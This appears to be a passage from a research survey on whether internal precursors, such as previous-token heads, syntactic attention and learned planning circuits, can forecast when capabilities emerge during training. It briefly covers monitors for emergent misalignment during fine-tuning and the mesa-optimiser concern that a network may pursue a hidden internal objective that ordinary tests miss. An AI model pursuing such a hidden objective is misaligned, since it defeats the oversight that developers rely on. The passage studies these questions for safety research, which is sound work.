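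Nanda and colleagues could follow the circuit's growth but had no way to predict when it would take over. Their setting was also unusual, in that the networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar pressure, and the delay in generalising disappeared with enough training data. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large language models, which typically train on far more data and repeat it much less.

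### Hidden progress without memorisation

A second example is sparse parity, the task of finding which few digits in a long string determine the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on fresh random strings at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Most networks still did no better than chance for a long time before their error fell sharply. They might seem to have found the right digits by luck.

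The timing of the runs' success suggests that they didn't succeed by luck. The first few steps would be the most likely time for a random search to succeed, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they were trained on different examples.

The networks were making steady progress. At each step, training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Barak and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, the gradient is slightly larger for weights attached to the digits that matter. Each step therefore strengthens those weights a little more than the others.

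They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies several sums together, each containing one relevant digit. The weight on each relevant digit grows in proportion to the product of the weights on the others, so growth is slow at first and then very fast. With three relevant digits and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight equals 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of training completed. It reaches 2 halfway through training, 10 after 90 per cent and 100 after 99 per cent. If each sum also includes about 10,000 irrelevant digits, their random contributions typically amount to about 100. The network therefore does no better than chance until nearly the end of training, even though the relevant weights grow throughout.

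Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any single weight since the start of training as a progress measure. It rose gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat. It also looked different when they trained a network on pure noise, a simple version of a blocked run in which there was nothing to learn.

This measure came from the theory, and unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the solution (here, which digits matter). However, these networks had only one thing to learn. In a language model learning thousands of things at once, a large change in one weight would not show which ability was about to appear.

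### Induction heads and in-context learning arrive together

Induction heads are the best-known case in language models, but the evidence does not show that they form before in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues tested every attention head at each checkpoint and found that induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. For large models, they had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to tell whether the heads formed slightly earlier. They also point out that a third change, such as the network learning to combine the work of different layers, could have caused both.

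To test whether the connection was causal, they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head compares its query with a key, a list of numbers that represents each earlier position. Normally, the key contains nothing about the preceding token unless an earlier layer has copied that information over. The "smeared key" design blends the two directly:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

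Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. A head can then find the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token without relying on another layer.

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should have one too, and deeper models with smeared keys might have theirs sooner. Both happened. A forecaster who had only fitted curves to standard one-layer models would have had no reason to expect the first result, because those models never gain much in-context learning. Understanding the mechanism helped researchers predict a jump in a kind of model where nobody had seen one, but not when in training it would occur. Olsson and colleagues consider these results weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

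### Gradual parts can produce an abrupt total

Accuracy can jump sharply even though the parts of the circuit behind it can develop smoothly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in two-layer transformers trained on a matching task. The network sees two handwritten characters, each with a label, then a third character that matches one of them, and it must give the matching label. The labels change at random between examples, so memorising them doesn't help. The network stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for a while, guessing between the two labels it was shown, then quickly reached almost 100 per cent.

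Many heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. Accuracy was about 98 per cent whether the strongest head was the only one switched on or the only one switched off. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing.

Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp jump to the combined effect of many gradually changing heads. That can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues also saw a jump when they allowed the network only one head in its second layer. They attribute the jump to three parts of the circuit that depend on each other. One carries information forward from the previous token, another finds the match, and the third copies the label to the output.

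The researchers tested this by clamping part of the computation, which means holding it in its finished form from the first step of training so that the network has to learn only the rest. Loss fell smoothly when the network had to learn only the copying, and almost as smoothly when it had to learn only the final matching step. Loss fell suddenly when the network had to learn several parts together.

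A toy version shows why. Suppose the strength of the whole circuit is the product of the strengths of its three parts. Each part starts at 0.1 and should reach 1, and the loss is the squared gap between the product and 1. If training follows the gradient until each part reaches 0.9, the run looks like this:

| Share of training completed | Strength of each part | Strength of the whole circuit | Loss compared with the start |
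|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 53% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 85% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 77% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.729 | 7% |

Just after the halfway point, each part has doubled in strength, but the loss has fallen by only about 1 per cent. A good measure of any one part would therefore give earlier warning than the loss.

Finding a good measure of whether a mechanism has formed is harder. Researchers often track induction heads by checking whether first-layer heads attend to the previous token, but this measure can make the mechanism look ready long before the ability appears. When Singh and colleagues gave a network perfect previous-token attention from the start, the jump in ability still occurred and had a similar shape.

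The part that most delays learning also depends on the training data. More kinds of characters made matching slower to learn, while more labels made copying slower to learn. A measure that worked well on one dataset could therefore track the wrong part on another.

Theory can sometimes also predict timing, but the prediction may apply only to the simplified network the theory describes. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in their minimal setting grows with the square of the context length. In the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to models trained on ordinary text, longer contexts instead mean fewer training updates before induction heads emerge. Longer passages of real text contain more repetition to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

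### A mechanism can outlast the ability

Internal structures can also take on new roles. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a similar matching task in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. In their version, each of 12,800 kinds of characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the context or remember it.

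To find out whether the network was using the context or labels it had learned in training, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early on, the network gave the swapped label, so it was relying on the context. Between roughly 3 and 20 million training sequences, this in-context learning faded, and the network shifted to giving the label it had learned in training. It still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context, but it no longer mattered which character the label was next to.

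The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads barely changed during this shift. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the network behaved almost as before. The change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Someone who checked only that the second-layer heads were intact would have missed the loss of the ability they originally supported.

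Barez and colleagues describe related changes in language models. Induction heads can take on a different role in learning from examples, and different components can come to carry out the same algorithm. A measure that works at one checkpoint may therefore need retesting later in the same training run.

### Syntactic attention comes before grammar

The best example of a mechanism appearing first in a model trained on ordinary text comes from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained it on books and Wikipedia, using three random seeds. They studied attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. To track the mechanism, they measured the share of words for which the most suitable head picked out the correct grammatical partner. To track behaviour,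 they used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

In all three runs, the internal measure rose sharply, and BLiMP accuracy then began to rise sharply. Both changes happened during a steep drop in loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. They also appeared with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

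Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| Version of training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Score on other language tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
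| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

With the structure constantly suppressed, neither the internal spike nor a clear break in grammatical ability appeared. This is evidence that the ability depended on the structure. But the model still scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have handled some of the grammar in other ways.

Suppressing syntactic attention briefly gave the model a small advantage, which disappeared with longer training. When it was suppressed for too long, the spike never happened, even after the penalty ended. By then, the model had adopted another strategy, which began to show in its loss at about 6,000 steps.

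A forecaster should be cautious about this measure because a higher value did not reliably mean greater ability. Encouraging syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the model worse at other tasks. The measure also did not correlate with ability across normal runs with different seeds. It was useful for tracking the order of events within a run, but a poor way to compare models.

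Second, the internal measure rose before BLiMP accuracy did, but not before every behavioural sign. Loss began its steep drop when syntactic attention appeared, and scores on the other language tasks also rose abruptly. Someone watching the loss would have known just as early that something was changing. The internal measure could also show that the change involved grammar, which would be useful, but it would not give more time to prepare.

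### Recall circuits form during a plateau

An experiment with invented biographies shows a longer gap and tests more directly what happens during it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short texts about fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To separate knowledge from memorised sentences, they tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

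The model first learned which attributes were common overall. Its loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about particular people. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the model learned to attend more and more to people's names, while its loss hardly changed. To recall someone's birthplace, it must carry information from the person's name to the point where it predicts the city. Until it attends to the name, errors in predicting the city do little to correct the part of the network that handles the name.

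To check that attention patterns were holding the model back, the researchers trained new models from scratch, each using the attention patterns from one checkpoint of an earlier training run. The new models learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from only 500 or 1,000 steps into training were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model's attention was concentrated on words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "native of", and little of it went to names. A progress measure based on attention to names would therefore fall before it rose.

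This is good evidence that a necessary mechanism can form while behaviour stays flat. But a forecaster might predict the end of the plateau without looking inside the model, because the plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. A few small runs could establish that relationship. The same three phases appeared in recurrent networks, which use a running internal state instead of attention, so a measure based on attention would not work for them.

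### Measures made with hindsight

Almost all of these measures depend on knowledge of a finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues took their five frequencies from a fully trained network. Olsson and colleagues knew about induction heads from their earlier work on trained two-layer models. Chen and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues both relied on earlier studies of how trained language models handle grammar and facts. Barak and colleagues' measure is a partial exception, since it came from a theory of how training would proceed.

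Nearly all this evidence is retrospective, so Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey that researchers need to test the signals by making predictions before the outcome is known. Hindsight makes the signals' track record look better than it is, because researchers usually start with an ability that did appear and search for something that changed earlier. In a large network, something nearly always will have. Researchers seldom check how often the same internal change occurs without the ability following, so nobody knows the rate of false alarms. Howe tested forecasts issued before the event and observes that no earlier work on warning signals had done so.

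Some measures made with hindsight could be reused on later models. The five frequencies are specific to one network, so researchers would have to find them again for another. But the tests for induction heads and syntactic attention detect what a head does, wherever it is in the network, and they have worked across many models or random seeds. A developer could run them during a new training run without first reverse-engineering the model. This helps only with abilities that an earlier model has acquired and researchers have explained, because the measure is built from the finished mechanism.

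## Can an internal precursor forecast a capability in advance?

At least one internal precursor can forecast a capability in small networks. Howe used previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, to forecast when small transformers would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The warning typically came about 85 per cent of the way to that point, and most forecasts were correct, even in new settings where Howe fixed every rule before training began. But the method failed completely in a language that Howe designed to make it fail, and several other signals fail simpler checks.

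### Thirty runs with different random starts

The 30 networks each had two layers and learned an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and some stretches of text repeat. Howe varied the distance between a stretch and its repeat because the first design had let networks copy by position without learning induction.

The behavioural score is the copy advantage, which measures how much better a network predicts random sequences when they repeat. The event occurs when this advantage reaches 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. At 2 nats, the typical probability given to the right token is about seven times as high when the sequence repeats. The alarm sounds when an internal score, which measures how strongly first-layer heads attend to the previous token, reaches 0.10.

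The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975. The rank correlation between alarm times and event times was 0.977. The rule based on training loss matched this correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps too late. A third signal, the slow rise in copying before the jump, did not predict when the jump would come (a correlation of −0.03).

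Rank correlation can't distinguish the first two signals because it only measures whether the alarms come in the same order as the events. Suppose three runs acquire the ability at steps 5,700, 6,400 and 7,100. Alarms 1,000 steps before each event have a perfect rank correlation, but so do alarms 50 steps after each event. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and predicted that the precursor would score higher. It tied, so Howe recorded the prediction as a failure and now reports both correlation and lead time.

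Other kinds of monitoring have the same problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studies alarms for text that degenerates into a loop. Four methods scored equally on a standard measure of how well an alarm separates good responses from bad ones, but one covered more than three times as much of the period before the loop as some of the others. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm meant to predict when fine-tuning will make a model misbehave broadly. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred, the alarm came early in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in 4. The median lead was zero, so the method detects misbehaviour well but gives almost no warning of it.

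The precursor made the forecast more precise, but the more precise forecast came only about 975 steps before the model learned to copy. After 30 runs with the same settings, a forecaster could already say, before training began, that the next run would probably learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The equation from batch and context size would likewise give one date for all 30 runs. When Howe used half of the runs to set the forecast's margin of error, the precursor narrowed the 1,750-step window to 300 steps, and the forecast was correct for all 15 of the other runs.

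That precision could matter more for capabilities whose timing varies more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models acquire some capabilities at very different points in training depending on their random starting weights. A forecast based only on the settings can't predict such differences.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

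To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 blocked runs with the same method. Ten used text with no repetition, and five used one-layer networks, which cannot form the circuit. None raised an alarm. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never went above 0.061.

This is a smaller achievement than it seems, because the runs without repetition lacked both the precursor and the ability. They therefore provide no case in which the precursor formed without the ability. Howe had expected the precursor to form in these runs, but it did not, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next one in that language.

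The number of runs also limits the conclusion. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of staying silent through ten blocked runs. Howe requires at least five blocked runs in each part of the data because an earlier threshold, tuned against just one, gave a meaningless result.

### Two blind tests

Howe then froze the rule. The alarm would sound at a score of 0.10, and the forecast would be that the ability appears 825 to 1,125 steps later. Only after recording this did Howe train networks on settings that the rule had never met:

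| Test | What changed | Events inside the forecast window | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Second | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

Howe designed the window to be right 90 per cent of the time, so 9 out of 10 is the expected result. Howe fixed the threshold and the window in advance, so nobody could adjust them after seeing the results, although the record of this is in Howe's own public code repository and no outside body held it.

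### A language that triggers false alarms

In the next experiment, Howe built a language in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one. This makes a previous-token head useful for prediction even when the text doesn't repeat. As Howe predicted, the alarm failed. It went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although none of those networks could learn to copy.

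Ordinary text is more like this second language, because the last two tokens usually predict the next one better than the last token alone. A previous-token head in a real language model may therefore form for reasons unrelated to induction.

The revised alarm required two signs at the same evaluation: a high previous-token score and the start of a gradual rise in copying. Neither was reliable alone, as the copying signal also gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in either language. In the second language, it put all ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

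The most reliable predictor in these experiments is therefore partly behavioural. Howe still used knowledge of the mechanism to identify which two signals should appear together before induction forms. But the result is evidence against relying on a monitor that measures only the network's internals, since a circuit can form because it is useful for something else.

### The event comes at about 1.19 times the alarm

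The lead of roughly 975 steps between alarm and event depends on how fast a network trains. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, made the lead 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs, covering both languages and all the changes to the settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to the event. Half of the runs fell between 82.5 and 86.5 per cent, and all of them between 73.9 and 89.8. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the new rule:

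event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time

For example, here are the forecasts for one network whose alarm sounds at step 5,000 and another, training more slowly, whose alarm sounds at step 10,000:

| Alarm | Forecast with the fixed lead | Central forecast with the proportional rule | Range with the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | 5,825 to 6,125 | 5,950 | 5,550 to 6,800 |
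| Step 10,000 | 10,825 to 11,125 | 11,900 | 11,100 to 13,600 |

The fixed lead passed the first two blind tests because both rules give the same forecast for the first network, but their forecasts differ for the second network.

Howe found the proportion by looking back over finished runs, so it needed to be tested on new ones. For that test, the range was fixed in advance and the learning rate was one that no earlier run had used. All five new events fell inside the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time, and no blocked run raised an alarm.

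The stated range is so wide that the test is fairly easy to pass. For an alarm at step 5,000, the range covers 1,250 steps, not much less than the 1,750-step spread of the original 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful when a forecaster doesn't know how fast a new configuration will learn. The fixed lead is more precise for familiar settings.

Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84 per cent. Howe suggests that different things the network could learn compete for its updates, but has not tested this explanation. If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared at the end of a three-month training run, the alarm would come about two weeks earlier. There is no evidence yet that the proportion holds for any ability except induction.

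### Checkpoints of public models

Howe also looked for the same sequence in five models that other people had trained. They came from Pythia, a family of open language models released with many checkpoints, and had 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the copy advantage was 0.02 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had jumped to 9.7 nats. In four of the five models, the precursor passed its threshold at an earlier checkpoint than the best loss rule did.

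Two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order:

| Model | Checkpoint with the precursor but not the ability | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Checkpoint by which the ability had formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

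These results show that the order isn't limited to small networks trained on artificial languages, but they don't test the forecast. Under the proportional rule, an alarm at or before 1 billion tokens means OLMo 2's event should occur by about 1.4 billion, but the next useful checkpoint is at 21 billion, too late to check this. All five Pythia models made the jump at the same checkpoint, as expected from their shared batch and context sizes, so there were no differences in timing to predict. Nobody has trained a version of Pythia or OLMo in which induction cannot form, so there is no way to count false alarms.

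*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models from the Pythia and OLMo families, each with about a billion active parameters, at ten checkpoints per model. It finds that induction heads form one or two checkpoints before the capability measure it pairs with them, while previous-token heads form at the same checkpoint as theirs. This is consistent with Howe, who used previous-token heads to forecast induction, which develops later. But it shows that how much warning a head gives depends on which capability it is compared with.

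In the same work, models lose some of their early induction heads and gain others as training continues, so a monitor that follows one head could lose track of the circuit. Howe avoids this by taking the highest score among the heads at each checkpoint. Abilities can also fade, as when the smallest Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. An alarm designed to sound once would miss that decline.

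### How far the result reaches

The forecasts cover one ability in two-layer networks. They come from a single author using one consumer graphics card, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. Researchers had already worked out the induction circuit, but Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a scoring scheme can't replace the separate research needed to find one.

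The behavioural comparison was also limited, because Howe tested the precursor against only a threshold on training loss and early copying. A predictor trained on the complete loss histories of many runs might give more warning than either. The experiments therefore support only the modest claim that mechanistic evidence gave earlier warning of induction in these networks than two simple behavioural rules did.

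### Forecasting grokking

Howe developed the scoring scheme on 466 runs of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. The runs included transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, altered training methods changed the timing of the jump by up to a factor of about 100.

On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay, on new runs with ordinary training. It failed when Howe tested it on runs with altered training. The forecaster had learned to issue a warning only when the weights had shrunk to a suitable overall size, which reduced false alarms. The altered runs held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise, so weight size no longer indicated whether a network would generalise.

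A simpler probe, which measured what the network had learned regardless of the size of its weights, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning on the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. Combining the probe with limits on weight size, taken from earlier experiments on what causes the delay, worked best. This gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events. The limits were not fitted to the runs being forecast, and Howe concludes that knowledge of a mechanism carries over to new conditions better than fitted thresholds do. Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

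Some forecasts also failed outright. On arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. In the most impressive early result, a spectral probe that needed no labelled answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with fresh runs, it raised false alarms on networks that never generalised, because it had largely been detecting Howe's changes to the training.

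An earlier method uses only the loss curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from each run's training loss over the first 400 steps and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. A map of these strengths across the settings resembled a map of which networks had generalised by step 10,000. In one example, the network memorised its training data in under 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise, so a sign in the first 400 steps would appear long before it generalised.

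This forecasts whether a network will grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and they caution that high learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to generalisation. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the two maps could look alike even if oscillations had no predictive value beyond that of the settings. Howe's comparison of 30 runs with identical settings rules out that explanation for the previous-token head.

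### Signals that come early in every run

A signal can come long before an event just because it appears early in every training run. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tracks an internal signal, the extent to which a network's units share one way of representing the task. This signal usually appeared before grokking. However, in all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training data before it generalised, and on average memorisation came even earlier than the signal. Judged by lead time alone, memorisation would be the better warning, but it doesn't indicate whether a network will go on to generalise. The timing of the signal correlated only weakly with the timing of grokking (0.18). Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version's claim that the signal predicts when a circuit will form.

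*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports much longer lead times. The measure is how much the resulting weights differ when the same two updates are made in opposite orders. A larger difference means the loss is more curved around the network's current weights. This difference rose sharply before grokking, in one case 112,000 steps before grokking occurred at step 115,000.

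But the alarm says little about when the event will come. In three runs where a network learned to track how deeply brackets are nested, all with the same settings except for the random seed, the earliest alarm preceded the latest event:

| Alarm | Grokking | Grokking time divided by alarm time |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | Step 44,000 | 44 |
| Step 9,000 | Step 32,000 | 3.6 |
| Step 13,500 | Step 29,000 | 2.1 |

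With a learning rate ten times higher, the alarm triggered at step 200 in all three runs, which then grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. For Howe's precursor, the ratio stayed between 1.11 and 1.36 in all 80 runs.

Xu also finds that lead time closely follows a power law in the time to grokking. An alarm that always sounds near the start of training would produce such a relation almost automatically, because its lead time is nearly the whole time to grokking. In a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu accepts that the measure also rises in runs that never generalise, so it can't be used to identify the runs that will. In experiments, suppressing part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking, which suggests that the curvature is involved in the process but doesn't show that it predicts the outcome well.

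Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, checked for false alarms. One measure tracks how closely a network's weights resemble single waves, a sign of the clock-like algorithm for modular addition. In their transformers, it raised an alarm before grokking in all 14 successful runs, with a median lead of 7,625 steps, but also in all seven runs that never grokked. Some of those seven might have generalised with more training, and Howe would treat alarms on such runs as legitimate. However, the measure also raised an alarm in all five of their simpler networks trained on randomly shuffled answers, where there was nothing to generalise.

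In those simpler networks, Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, threshold and initial baseline period. Only one gave early warning in every successful run and no false alarms. It used the size of the gradient, with a baseline from the first 5,000 steps, and gave a median lead of 2,500 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same measure gave false alarms on all five blocked runs. With a baseline of 10,000 steps, it gave false alarms on three blocked runs and early warning in only 3 of 15 successful runs. One clean result in 63 could easily be luck, and they call it exploratory.

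General measures are also poor at predicting which ability will appear next. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) followed eight tasks at three levels of difficulty in networks of five sizes, for a total of 120 events. The best measure was the effective number of dimensions in a network's activations. On hard tasks, it changed before the ability appeared in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the network. However, it mostly separated easy tasks from hard ones, which can be done from the task descriptions alone. When the order in which two abilities appeared differed between network sizes, the measure predicted the change only 26 per cent of the time. In Pythia models, it did not consistently change before the tested abilities appeared.

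Billa suggests that precise timing may require measures built from the mechanism behind each task. Attention patterns are a plausible basis for such measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint made the model show the ability before it would have appeared naturally. The model had therefore lacked the ability because it had not yet learned where to attend. But the paper also found that the ability emerged as the model learned these patterns, so it is unclear whether monitoring them would give enough warning.

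## Can learned search be found inside a network before behaviour reveals it?

Researchers have found learned search inside small game-playing networks, and editing the plans stored there changes the networks' behaviour. But nobody has shown that the search formed before the behaviour it supports. When researchers followed one such network through training, its plans and the benefits of planning developed over the same period.

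### Why search would be a new kind of computation

Learned search is a procedure that a network acquires in training and runs internally to compare possible future steps and choose among them. It is the standard example of a qualitatively new computation because it can work where stored responses fail. For example, if someone moves a wall in a familiar maze, a network that has only stored good routes is stuck, but one that can trace several routes internally and compare where they end can handle the change, because it needs to know only how moves work.

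A forecaster could miss a network's shift to learned search because past scores would reflect the old method. Once search worked, it might help with many tasks at once, including some that nobody had tested. But the improvement might be smooth if the network first looked one step ahead, then two, then three.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a safety concern that search also raises. Any search needs a criterion for which outcomes are better, and training shapes that criterion only indirectly. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that searches for ways to achieve its own internal objective. Pursuing that objective might lead to the same actions as the training objective in familiar situations but different ones elsewhere, so ordinary tests could miss the difference. For years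 this was mostly theory. *Pacing outside the box*, a post from the research organisation FAR AI, attributes the lack of experiments partly to not having a clear example to study.

### Three tests for search

Strong play does not prove that a network searches, since a large enough stock of good rules can also produce strong play. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. That suggests three tests:

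1. A probe can read future steps from the network's activations, and does so much better than a similar probe that sees only the raw input. Otherwise the probe might be working out the answer itself.
2. The network considers alternatives, and drops or changes a plan that would turn out badly.
3. Editing the represented plan changes the network's choice in the way the edit implies.

A network can pass the first test without searching. If it always goes left and then up, its activations may well contain information about the second move while it is making the first. It could pass both the first and third tests by forming a single plan and following it. Search requires comparing alternative plans, which is the hardest part to demonstrate.

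### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search program or a model of the game. The network stores its activations in grids that line up with the board, and runs its three layers three times before each move.

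The network rivalled systems with search built in. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving it extra time before its first move, by showing it the opening position ten times, raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. This looked like planning, but other mechanisms might have produced the same effect.

Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves in a network of this design. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" if the event would not happen in the rest of the game. For the player's movements, probes given a three-by-three patch of final-layer activations scored about 0.87 for each direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes given the same patch of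 the board itself scored between 0.33 and 0.35.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the network's repeated passes, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. It also planned routes on boards with no player, which had never appeared in training. It responded less well when the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, sometimes keeping the longer route.

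These are selected examples, but an experiment on thinking time supports them. The researchers designed levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player will need later. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed two extra steps to do so when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search working backward from the far end of the corridor would show this pattern, because a longer corridor takes longer to trace.

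For the third test, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Without interference, the network took the short way. They then edited its activations to mark the short way as "never" and point the start of the plan along the long one. An edit counted as successful if the network solved the level by the long way:

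| Layer edited | Player's path, real edit | Player's path, random edit | Box's route, real edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can steer the network away from it. The evidence is therefore the difference in success rate between the real and random edits, which is large in every case except boxes in the first layer.

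Edits could also improve the network's play. It failed another 200 levels unless it had extra thinking time. Writing part of the right plan into its activations let it solve some of these levels without the extra time.

### How the plans grow

Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the planning procedure to particular weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations aligned with the board. They found that 59 of these, which they call path channels, store planned movements. For example, a high value at one square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

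1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player by starting short stretches of path beside them.
2. Other weights extend each stretch square by square, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour straight lines over turns, so paths mostly turn when they can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which stop a path from growing into them. These values can also spread back along the path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative.
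4. When two paths would send the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The last two steps are good evidence that the network compares routes. In a level with two equally long routes, both appeared in the activations at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression, both stayed active.

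They also tested whether the network relied on plans it had stored earlier. Erasing what the path channels carried over from previous steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To check that this wasn't just because there were more path channels, they repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the success rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The main components also appeared in four other networks they trained independently.

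In one case, understanding a network's mechanism revealed an ability that the network could have after a small change. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Researchers knew which weights extended its paths, so they multiplied those weights by 1.4. This kept long paths stable, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. But this is only one level, and the ability depended on the researchers' intervention, so the result is not a forecast of what further training would produce.

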